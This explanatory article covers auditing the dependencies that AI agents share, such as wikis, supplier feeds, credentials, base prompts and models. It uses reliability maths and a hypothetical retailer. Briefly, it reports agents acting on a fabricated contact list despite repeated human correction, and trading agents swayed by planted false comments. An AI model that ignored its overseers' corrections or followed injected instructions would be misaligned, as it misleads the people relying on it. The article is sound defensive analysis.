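# Auditing the dependencies that AI agents share: retrieval sources, tool credentials and system prompts

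## What is a shared dependency, and why does it matter when agents do different jobs?

A shared dependency is anything that two or more kinds of AI agent work rely on, so that a fault in it can affect them all. It may be a document that several agents read, an account they use to operate other systems, or the standing instructions they start from. Organisations share these because one policy document is easier to keep current than four, and one account is quicker to set up than several. But sharing also means that jobs which look unrelated, such as paying refunds and ordering stock, can go wrong on the same day for the same reason, even if each one passed its own tests.

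Auditing these dependencies means listing them, working out which could do the most damage, and taking the overlap into account before letting agents act with less human review. There is no settled standard for this under one name. Reliability engineers have long studied failures with a common cause, cloud auditors trace what supposedly independent servers share, and identity specialists manage who holds which credentials. Much of what follows adapts their methods to agents, with which there is far less experience.

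### What an agent takes from its parts

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model pursues a goal by operating other software. The model itself is a program that is trained on a great deal of text and only produces text. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that assembles what the model reads, calls tools and keeps track of the work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which the agent plans its next step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again.

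For an audit, it helps to distinguish what each dependency gives the agent. The model supplies general ability, along with any blind spots it has. The base prompt is whatever standing instructions several agents have in common, typically describing the agent's role, its limits and when to ask a person. Retrieval sources are the document stores, databases, feeds and websites from which an agent fetches text while it works. They supply facts that can't be in the model's training data, such as this week's returns policy. A tool credential is a key, token or account that lets the agent operate another system.

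Unlike retrieval sources and system prompts, credentials determine what an agent can do, whatever its instructions. A model may fail to follow a prompt that forbids refunds above €200, but it can't issue those refunds through an account that lacks permission to make them.

### Why permission goes by kind of action

An action class is a kind of agent action, such as issuing refunds or changing prices, that the organisation permits and reviews as a unit. Promotion is a decision to let an action class run with less human review than before, and demotion is a decision to require more.

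*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) explains why trusting or distrusting an agent as a whole is too coarse. An agent that restarts a service can usually undo a mistake with another restart. If the same agent replaces the passwords and keys that other systems use, a mistake can cut those systems off and lock the operators out of the tools they need for recovery. Hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that the agent can replace keys safely. Jarmak therefore records approvals, human corrections and outcomes separately for each class of action, and warns that a combined figure can stay steady while the rates for individual classes move in opposite directions.

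Other papers also set autonomy by task or skill. In an example from *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a software team lets agents install routine updates on their own, but requires a human-approved plan and step-by-step review for any change to the login system. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets autonomy separately for each skill. A human must authorise each increase, and autonomy is automatically reduced when quality drops.

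Sorting permission this way works well for risks in the action itself, such as irreversibility, but less well for risks in what different actions depend on. Two action classes can have separate records, reviewers and limits and still use the same retrieved page. Jarmak comes close to this point, noting that a track record describes the model version, prompts and harness that produced it, and that a change to any of them reopens the question of permission. If four classes share a base prompt, one edit to it reopens that question for all four.

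### One cause, or a fault that travels

When several things fail from one cause, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has stricter criteria. Two or more components must fail or deteriorate within a chosen period, and the explanation must include both a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever exposes all the components to that cause. The NRC also counts a component with a hidden deficiency that would have made it fail if the plant had needed it.

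The nuclear definitions of cause and coupling mechanism concern equipment, but both ideas also apply to agents. If three action classes read a policy document that contains a wrong sentence, the sentence is the cause and their shared use of the document is the coupling mechanism. An action class that has read the sentence is already part of the failure, even if no customer has yet asked a question that would expose the error.

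A different kind of trouble starts in one agent and passes to others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, set out six ways in which agents can fail together although one organisation controls them all. The work comes from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, as does the 2026 report by the same group. Five of the six failure modes depend on what agents pass to, or expect of, one another:

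- In cascading reliability failures, an agent accepts another's mistake as a sound input and builds on it.
- In inter-agent communication failures, the receiver misreads a message, or the sender leaves out something the receiver needed.
- Conformity bias leads agents to reinforce one another's errors until agreement looks like evidence.
- Deficient theory of mind means that an agent acts on a wrong picture of what the others know or will do.
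- Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents that each pursue their own target produce a bad result for the organisation.

Monoculture collapse can happen without any exchange between agents. Agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs, and the paper traces this vulnerability to the system's specification.

Two of their invented scenarios show the difference. In a manufacturer's supply chain, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A person who questioned the purchase order would also have prevented the factory changes and the truck bookings. In the other scenario, five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, miss a new scheme because the model consistently misclassifies its wording.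 These agents don't hand work to each other, so there is no step between them where someone could stop the error, and their agreement is mistaken for confidence.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, proposes telling such cases apart by removing the interaction between the agents and checking whether the effect persists. If it stays much the same, the interaction did not cause it. The survey also notes that shared prompts and evidence sources, as well as a shared model, can make the behaviour of several agents correlate. Adding shared credentials to this list rests more on ordinary security practice than on research into agents.

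The distinction determines which remedies are worth trying. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted faults in the messages between agents. Agents in a flat arrangement still completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies, because the correct evidence could reach them by another path. Rerouting messages would not help agents that had each read the same wrong page. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, make the same distinction mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They treat contagion as dependent on the links between agents, and a bad update or a poisoned dependency as a common shock to the whole group.

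Real incidents can combine the two. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues describes one from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in a common digital environment. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. One agent's error had become a retrieval source for the others, so an audit has to check who can write to a source as well as who reads it.

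Common causes deserve particular attention now because of how organisations deploy agents. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for the 2026 report, and found that organisations have several agents but rarely connect them by design. Those agents could still all use one account, even though the organisation might reasonably conclude that they cannot infect one another.

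### A retailer with four action classes

The example throughout is an invented retailer whose agents issue refunds, change prices, order stock and write messages to customers. The setting is plausible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (2026) describes retail agents moving from recommending products to managing inventory and completing purchases. The retailer keeps its rules in an internal policy wiki and receives costs and availability through a supplier feed. A service account (an account for software rather than a person) gives agents access to the shop's payment, pricing and ordering systems. A separate mail token lets them send messages.

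| Action class | Policy wiki | Supplier feed | Service account | Mail token | Base prompt | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Price changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stock orders | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer messages | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Price changes rely on every dependency except the mail token. Stock orders and customer messages have no document or account in common, but both rely on the base prompt and the model. Only one class of action uses the mail token, so that dependency is not shared.

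Suppose an employee updating the wiki enters 31 May instead of 31 March as the last day of a price-match offer. Wang and colleagues distinguish between a fault (a candidate cause), an error (a deviation in the system's state) and a failure (a breach of what the system should deliver). Here the fault is the typing slip, the error is the wrong date in each agent's working text, and the failures begin in April. Refund agents pay claims they should refuse, pricing agents keep matching competitors, and customers receive messages saying the offer is still open, which brings in more claims. A manager who compares the refunds with the messages will find that they agree. Testing each action class in February would have revealed nothing, because the wiki was still correct then.

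A fault in the supplier feed affects a different pair, the pricing and ordering agents. The supplier starts quoting the cost of a single item instead of a case of twelve without telling the retailer, so a case that cost €24 now appears to cost €2. Pricing agents divide that by twelve, get a cost of about 17 cents an item, and set prices far below the true cost of €2. Ordering agents see a bargain and buy more. The items sell quickly at the low prices, and those sales seem to justify further orders, so a spreading failure adds to the common-cause one.

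Shared information can also do harm when it is correct. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues includes a retail scenario in which an ordering agent and a pricing agent both receive a forecast that demand for retro game consoles will surge. One orders heavily and the other raises prices by 250%, so demand collapses just as the stock arrives. To prevent this, the retailer would have had to notice that ordering and pricing both respond to the same forecast, because checking the forecast for mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

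The service account has no content for an agent to misread, but its key can expire or be stolen. If the key expires overnight, refunds, price changes and stock orders all stop. Customer messages use a separate token, so they continue and may promise refunds that no agent can pay. An outage like this draws attention quickly. A stolen key is more dangerous because whoever holds it can pay refunds, change prices and order goods, and the logs show all of it under one account name. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues lists shared credentials among the reasons an organisation may be unable to trace an agent's action to an accountable person.

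Every agent in the table uses the base prompt. After complaints about needless questions, someone adds a line telling agents to make a reasonable assumption when a detail is missing. The change may work as intended for customer messages. But refund agents now assume a purchase date when the receipt is unreadable, ordering agents assume a quantity, and pricing agents assume that last month's cost still holds. Four human employees would probably each interpret this instruction differently, and one of them would ask what it meant. Reid and colleagues point out that agents built from one specification can all repeat the same flaw, which has no counterpart in a workforce of people who think independently.

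All four action classes also run on one language model. An update from its provider, or a type of table that it regularly misreads, can affect refunds, prices, stock and messages at the same time. Even if the retailer gave each action class its own credentials, rotated the sources its agents read and wrote different system prompts, all four would still share the model. In Nagaraj and Lee's framework, the average loss in the worst cases has a floor, however many agents share the model. Their parameters are illustrative, so the result gives no estimate of how high that floor is for an actual company.

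Moving some action classes to a second model would help, though perhaps less than the retailer hopes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

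## How much more often do action classes fail together when they share a dependency?

Two of the retailer's action classes, refunds and price changes, depend on the policy wiki. We assume for now that they share nothing else. In any quarter, there is a probability q that the wiki contains an error that makes both classes fail. Each class can also fail by itself with probability r, perhaps because a receipt scans badly or a pricing tool has a bug. These separate failures are independent of each other and of errors in the wiki.

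Both classes fail whenever the wiki does. In the other quarters, a fraction 1 − q of the total, both fail only if each happens to fail by itself, which has probability r². Together that makes

P(both fail) = q + (1 − q)r²

The same reasoning gives the probability that a single class fails, p = q + (1 − q)r.

Suppose q and r are both 1%, chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from a real company. Each class then fails in 1.99% of quarters. Two independent classes with that failure rate would both fail in the same quarter with probability p², or 0.04%, about once in 2,500 quarters. Two classes that share the wiki both fail with probability 1.01%, about once in 100 quarters. The co-failure ratio is the actual probability of joint failure divided by what it would be if the failures were independent, which here is about 25.

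Testing each class alone would not reveal the difference, because these tests estimate p, which is 1.99% whether or not the classes share a dependency.

The ratio measures the error in assuming independence, not the level of danger. If q and r were both 0.1%, the ratio would rise to about 250, even though joint failures would be ten times rarer. If q stayed at 1% but each class failed by itself in 5% of quarters, the ratio would drop to 3.5, even though joint failures would be slightly more common than before. Any report of a co-failure ratio should therefore include the joint probability.

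The formula also assumes that an error in the wiki always harms both classes, but many errors won't. If each class had an independent 50% chance of being affected, the joint probability would fall to 0.26% and the ratio to about 12. Adding more classes offers little protection. If all four of the retailer's classes depended on one part with the same figures, such as the base prompt, all four would still fail together in 1% of quarters, compared with about one quarter in 6.4 million if they were independent.

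### What splitting the part changes

Now give refunds and price changes a wiki each. Both wikis are as reliable as the old one, and they fail independently.

| In one quarter | One shared wiki | Two equally reliable wikis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of classes that fail | 0.0398 | 0.0398 |
| Both fail | 1.01% | 0.04% |
| Exactly one fails | 1.96% | 3.90% |
| At least one fails | 2.97% | 3.94% |

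On average, splitting has left the number of failures unchanged but spread them over more quarters, so the retailer has fewer very bad quarters and more mildly bad ones. Staff who handle incidents would be busier after the split.

This exchange is clearly worthwhile in much of reliability engineering, because the two components do the same job. If one of two cooling pumps fails, the other can keep the reactor cool, so only losing both is a disaster. But refunds and price changes aren't backups for each other, since correct prices don't recover money that refund agents paid out by mistake.

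So if a joint failure costs exactly twice as much as a single one, the expected loss is the same with one wiki or two, and paying for a second wiki only makes the retailer's losses less variable. Splitting the wiki reduces the expected loss when two failures at once cost more than two failures apart, which will often be the case. The same few people may have to repair both, and the company may be able to absorb one loss in a quarter but not two. One failure can also make another worse, as when mistaken messages about the price-match offer lead to more mistaken refunds.

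The usual argument for sharing is that one well-kept component beats several neglected ones. A team with one wiki may check every edit, whereas a team with two may let one of them go stale. How much worse the copies can be before splitting stops paying depends on what the retailer wants to avoid:

- To keep the chance of at least one failure at 2.97%, each copy would have to be better than the original, with an error in only 0.5% of quarters.
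- To keep the expected number of failures the same, each copy would have to be exactly as good.
- To keep the chance of a joint failure at 1.01%, each copy could have an error in as many as 9.1% of quarters, nine times the original rate.

An organisation can combine these into an expected financial loss. If a joint failure costs C times as much as one class failing alone, the expected loss, measured in single failures, is 2p + (C − 2) × P(both fail). Setting the loss with two copies equal to the loss with one shared wiki gives the highest class failure rate at which two copies are still worth having, ignoring the cost of running the second copy.

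| Cost of a joint failure, compared with one class failing alone | Break-even error rate of each copy |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0% |
| 4 times | 1.9% |
| 10 times | 4.1% |
| 100 times | 8.4% |

If a double failure does four times the damage of a single failure, and so twice the damage of two separate ones, separate copies are better only if each fails less than about twice as often as the shared original. A neglected wiki could easily exceed that limit. The case for sharing is therefore strong when double failures are merely inconvenient and upkeep is difficult, but weak when a double failure could ruin the company or a second copy needs hardly any upkeep.

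All of these figures for splitting assume that the copies fail independently. Even a small overlap in their errors makes joint failures much more likely. Suppose one employee updates both wikis from the same memo, so that a tenth of each wiki's errors also appear in the other. The chance of a joint failure is then about 0.14%, which is still far lower than 1.01% but more than three times what the retailer would expect from two independent wikis.

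### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often describe the overlap with a single number, the beta factor. It is the fraction β of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partner. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, suggests this model: engineers assign a share β of the failure rate to common causes and treat the rest as independent. For two components that each fail with a small probability p,

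P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

In the wiki example, the wiki accounts for 1 percentage point of each class's 1.99% failure probability, so β is about 0.50. Dividing the formula by p² gives a co-failure ratio of roughly β/p + (1 − β)², which is again about 25. When failures are rare, even a small β has a large effect on this ratio. If each class fails in 0.1% of quarters and only one failure in twenty has a shared cause, the ratio is about 51.

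The model is crude for larger groups because it treats every common cause as disabling all the components. Nuclear analysts now mostly use finer versions. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the alpha factor model, which the NRC relies on. Its alpha factors are the fractions of failure events in which exactly two components fail, exactly three, and so on up to the size of the group. Beta is a fraction of component failures rather than of events. In the wiki example, about a third of the events hit both classes, but those events account for half of all the failures.

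Either number has to be estimated from records of past failures, which are rarely plentiful enough. *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events* (Kelly and Hemphill, 1988), written for the NRC, compared the beta factor with four other estimators on simulated data as sparse as analysts' real records. The shortage has since grown worse because plants have fewer failures. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 common-cause events a year across US commercial reactors in 1997–2001, and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Complete common-cause failures fell from five a year to one every two years. Analysts already pool fifteen years of data for each estimate, and Ma and colleagues think they may need a new method.

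A company with a few agents is in a much weaker position. If the retailer's wiki fails in 1% of quarters, the first shared failure will come after 25 years on average. Long before then, the retailer will have replaced its agents, its model and probably its wiki.

Borrowing a value from another field is risky. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give a general estimate that 1.07% of failure events disable both pumps of a pair. If the retailer's action classes overlapped that little while each still failed in 1.99% of quarters, their co-failure ratio would be about 2 instead of 25. Nobody has data showing which ratio is closer to the truth for agents. Even for pumps, the estimate depends on the cause of failure, rising to 3.47% for environmental causes such as heat or vibration. Estimates also vary by type of equipment. The initial estimates for strainers are two to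 three times the generic ones, while those for pumps are 40–70% lower than the generic ones.

Ma and colleagues also suggest a way to rely less on the beta factor, by separating two kinds of failure in digital control systems. In the first, redundant copies of a program fail together, which is the classic case for a statistical factor. In the second, one control system serves several other systems with different functions, and its failure may disable them all. Analysts can see this second kind of dependency in the design, so they should model it explicitly instead of including it in a general percentage. The retailer's service account is a dependency of this kind. It can have its own q and list of action classes, leaving β for whatever nobody has managed to list, such as a blind spot common to two language models.

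### Separate parts can still fail together

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program, the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer wins. If the versions' faults are unrelated, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

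Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

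The programs were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. For some pairs, the excess was far greater than tenfold. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all 323. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

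The faults that Knight and Leveson examined overlapped because some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers working separately made mistakes in the same places. Nothing in the specification explained the overlap. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

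Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment had limits. The programmers were students, though some had professional experience, and no program was longer than about a thousand lines. They concluded that writing separate versions may help less than theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misstating what it had done. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

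Cost used to confine N-version programming mostly to safety-critical work. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how language models have made extra versions of a program cheap, so people have begun to experiment with large numbers of them. This makes the old result more relevant, since a company can now create many versions that look different but have the same weak points.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether different language models make different mistakes. The 60% agreement mentioned earlier comes from its test of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random among the three wrong options. In a second test, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and agreed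 on 42% of their joint errors, against 13% by chance. The 42% figure is more striking because it is more than three times the chance rate, while 60% is less than twice.

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did models built on the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

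These percentages show how often two models' wrong answers match on questions that both got wrong. They aren't co-failure ratios, because they don't show how often both models are wrong in the first place. They do measure how well one model can check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, because shared mistakes counted as correct. A retailer that has one model approve another's refunds should expect the same weakness.

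A hiring simulation in the same study comes closer to measuring joint failure. Up to 20 firms each used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and independent rankings, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have submitted poor applications that any competent reader would reject, in which case the gap between the two figures overstates the shared error.

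The simulation also produced evidence in favor of sharing. Firms hired the best applicants most reliably when they all used recent models. Those models agreed with each other more than a random selection did, but their extra accuracy outweighed the lost variety. The worst results came when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. This fits the two-wiki calculation, where the quality of the shared part and the number of parts both matter.

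Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, used simulated financial markets, which are a little closer to agents that act than multiple-choice questions are. They first gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each model's response that reacted sensibly to a gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models, and more strongly so for more capable ones.

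Correlation of this kind sets a limit on what variety can achieve. If N models have residual behaviour with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by N, so ρσ² remains. Ross and colleagues estimated ρσ² at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. An unlimited number of models would therefore remove only about half the variance, whereas ten independent models would remove nine-tenths.

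Unlike Kim and colleagues, the later study found no sign that models from the same company were more alike. But its seven models form only 21 pairs, while the 349 models that answered Kim's second question set form more than 60,000. Kim's study therefore deserves more weight on the effect of choosing another provider. Both studies found that correlation rises with ability, so better models are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves.

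Ross and colleagues then let the agents trade. Each market mixed language-model agents with traders who bought and sold at random. They traded one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the agents received accurate information, they agreed on the right answer, so replacing random traders with agents always brought the price closer to the true value.

In another set of markets, every agent read eight comments each round falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. Each additional agent now widened the average gap between price and true value. With no random traders left, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. Every agent's trades had pushed the price toward the true value under neutral comments, but under the false ones this held for 68% of trades by Gemini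 2.0 Flash, 54% by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The design makes the danger look larger and simpler than it would be in a company. The comments agreed perfectly and included an instruction, so the agents were partly just following it. Each market also used only one model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shared comments from that of the shared model. A falling price in a toy market is also a poor guide to the cost of a wrong refund.

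In the mathematical framework that Ross and colleagues use, mixing models removes the part of the correlation that comes from a common model but leaves the part that comes from common surroundings. If the retailer ran its pricing agents on one model and its ordering agents on another, both would still read €24 a case as €2 when the supplier changed its units.

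## How do you draw up an inventory of what deployed agents depend on?

Nuclear analysts can model a shared control system explicitly because it appears in the plant's design. A company with AI agents may have no equivalent document. If so, it has to create a dependency register, which lists the dependencies that each action class relies on.

The closest thing to official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The agencies recommend two registries. One lists agents and ties each agent's identity to the roles it may perform. Organisations should periodically compare this list with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't on it. The other lists third-party components, which should be up to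 date and come from trusted sources. The agencies also recommend logging which tools agents use, what information they retrieve, and any changes to their identities and privileges.

An organisation could do all this and still not know that refunds and customer messages rely on the same document. As the agencies describe them, neither registry links agents to the components they use. The retailer's policy wiki wouldn't appear in either, because it is neither an agent nor a third-party component.

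### What to write down

A dependency register needs a separate entry for each dependency of each action class. The retailer's register has 17 entries, covering four action classes and six dependencies. The nine fields below combine what software inventories record about components with what access reviews record about permissions. No standard prescribes these fields for agents.

Five of the 17 entries appear here as columns, with two new details. Refund and message agents now search the wiki through indexes, which are copies of its text prepared for searching. The retailer has replaced the service account's single key with a separate key for each action class.

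| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action class | Refunds | Customer messages | Refunds | Stock orders | Price changes |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of marketing | Head of customer service | Head of purchasing | Head of pricing |
| Dependency | Refund index | Help index | Payment key | Ordering key | Base prompt |
| Type | Retrieval source | Retrieval source | Tool credential | Tool credential | Standing instructions |
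| Version or snapshot | Built 2 November | Built 30 November | Issued 4 March | Issued 19 June | Revision 41 |
| Issuer or upstream origin | Policy wiki | Policy wiki | Service account | Service account | Agent team's code repository |
| Permissions actually granted | Read | Read | Pay refunds, change prices, order stock | Pay refunds, change prices, order stock | None |
| Who can change it | Any employee, through the wiki | Any employee, through the wiki | IT department | IT department | Six engineers |
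| Date last confirmed | 1 December | 1 December | 3 December | 3 December | 12 August |

The owner is the person who is responsible for the action class and needs to be told when a dependency changes. Owners often don't control these changes. For example, the head of customer service is responsible for refunds, but any employee can change what refund agents will read once the index is rebuilt.

The snapshot date shows which errors an agent could have read. If someone put a wrong date in the wiki on 15 November, the help index contains it and the refund index doesn't. Correcting the wiki on 1 December won't help customers until someone rebuilds the help index.

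The inventory should take permissions from the system that enforces them, because a design document shows only the intended permissions. The payment key in the table can also order stock, which no refund agent needs to do. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation checked only when it first deployed the agent. In this example, an attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments.

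An old confirmation date is a reason to check an entry before relying on it. If nobody can establish a value, the entry should say "unknown", since a reader may think a blank means there is nothing to record. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) gives the same advice about missing version numbers in its guidelines on listing the components of AI systems.

### Where to look, and what each search misses

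Declared configuration is the easiest place to start. It includes the settings, prompt templates and deployment files that determine which model, tools and sources an agent uses. It can also reveal dependencies that an agent has never used, such as a backup supplier feed.

Developers declare some types of dependency much more often than others. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and AI software. Libraries (packages of reusable code) were relatively easy to extract from the files where developers list them. Models and datasets were harder to identify, because only 2,008 applications (52%) listed the models they used and 308 (8%) directly mentioned their datasets. To find more datasets, the researchers had a language model search the descriptions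 of applications and models, then checked its suggestions by hand.

One likely reason for the difference is that software often won't run without the right libraries but runs fine without documentation of its training data. Retrieval sources probably fall in between, because an agent needs the address of an index to search it but doesn't need a list of the documents in it. The study covered public applications, many of them for generating images, and did not examine credentials, system prompts or documents that agents read while working. A company can inspect its own private settings, so it should be able to find more than the researchers did.

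Configuration also goes out of date, and some dependencies never appear in it. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents and tools can load new software packages while they run. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation turned out to share an unrecorded dependency, a package server.

The next place to look is the systems that issue credentials, which can list live keys, their permissions and, often, when they were last used. These lists will turn up keys that don't appear in any configuration file. Access logs from the payment, pricing and ordering systems then show what each key is actually used for.

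These logs don't distinguish between agents that use copies of one key. An issuer's list also omits keys from other issuers, such as a key that a supplier emailed to an employee. Public websites need no key, so an agent could rely on one every day without leaving a record in a credential system.

Traces can fill some of these gaps. A trace records what an agent did during one task, including the tools it called and the text it retrieved. Because traces show actual use, they can reveal a website that nobody declared, or that two agents with different settings fetched the same page.

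Traces often miss dependencies that agents rarely use. Suppose a retailer's refund agents consult a page on damaged furniture in one case out of 1,000. The probability that 500 randomly chosen traces all miss it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The retailer would need about 3,000 traces for a 95% chance of seeing the page at least once. Even that assumes the sampled cases are typical of the whole year, and traces from June won't show that agents use the Christmas returns policy, however many the retailer collects.

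Some activity leaves no trace. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that tools may operate outside an organisation's monitoring, and that agents may start sub-agents that operators can't see. Logs can also be so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to extract.

An agent may also retrieve a page without relying on it. The same guidance warns that agents with access to sources may still draw on what the model learned in training, often without making this clear. To check, the retailer can change a figure on a test copy of the page and run the same case several times with each version. If the decisions differ consistently, the agent relies on the page. If they don't, the page may still matter in other cases.

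Interviews can uncover dependencies that no system records. An employee who updates two wikis from the same memo can tell the interviewer about the memo, which software that scans the wikis may miss. Concrete questions work better than asking for a list of dependencies. An interviewer might ask what would stop if the service account failed on Monday, where staff would look up a disputed rule, or who last changed the supplier's file by hand. But people forget, and they may describe the official process instead of the one they follow. The person who set up an agent may also have left the company.

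These methods work best for agents that somebody already knows about. To find unregistered agents, the retailer can start from things that any agent needs. It can compare its register with bills from model providers, live credentials, scheduled jobs and network traffic to model services, then investigate whatever doesn't match.

The same search can find dormant agents, which are inactive but could restart because their credentials or triggers still work. A dormant agent may restart with outdated instructions and current access to the payment system. But it may also be meant to run only once a year, for instance to help with the annual stock count, so suspending its key and waiting to see whether anyone reports a problem is safer than deleting the agent immediately.

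Denying access to anything unregistered, as the six agencies recommend, makes this search depend less on someone remembering to do it. But an unregistered agent that uses a registered agent's key will still get access, which is one reason the agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity. This approach may also miss some agents, including those built into purchased software and those that employees run through personal accounts.

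Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one search finds n₁ entries, another finds n₂, and m entries appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Suppose the retailer finds 12 of its entries through configuration and 10 through traces, with 8 in both. That makes 14 different entries, and the formula estimates a total of 15, which suggests that one is still missing. In fact there are 17, so three are missing. The formula assumes that the two searches succeed or fail independently, but both are likely to miss an obscure dependency. The estimate is therefore usually too low, and is more useful as a warning to keep looking than as proof that the register is complete.

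### One dependency under two names

A register can list every direct dependency and still make shared ones look separate. The refund index and the help index have different names, and perhaps different builders, but both take their text from the policy wiki. The payment and ordering keys are different, but both belong to the service account.

To find such links, someone has to trace each dependency to its source, then trace that source in turn. The help index may come from the public help pages, which an employee copies from the wiki, which the legal department updates from a memo. A key leads to an account, and then to the administrators who control that account. It is sensible to stop when nobody in the organisation can inspect or change the next link, such as a supplier's own data source. The register should then record that the origin beyond that point is unknown.

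Model names can hide how much applications share. In the Hugging Face study, 2,059 of the 2,975 models that applications used directly appeared in only one application, but 42.8% of the directly used models were adaptations of other models. Ma, Quan and colleagues traced these relationships in both directions and found 109,211 models, 90.1% of which descended from 161.

That last figure overstates how much the applications have in common. The researchers deliberately collected the descendants of models they had already found, so most of the 109,211 were not models that any application used directly. Two descendants of one model may not share a particular fault, since further training may have removed it from one of them. A common ancestor is a reason to test two models for the same weakness.

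There are several ways to check whether two names refer to one thing:

- **Compare hashes.** A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Matching hashes show that two files are almost certainly identical. Different hashes don't show that the files have different origins, because two indexes of one wiki may divide the text in different ways.
- **Plant a marker.** Someone can add a harmless, distinctive sentence to a wiki page that agents don't use for decisions, wait for the next builds, and see which indexes return it. If an index doesn't return it, that may only mean that the index leaves out that page.
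- **Look for shared mistakes.** Two supplier feeds that misspell the same product name or omit the same item may get their data from one catalogue.
- **Ask the issuer.** A key may give no visible clue to its account, but the system that issued it should have a record. Disabling the account in a test environment shows which keys stop working.

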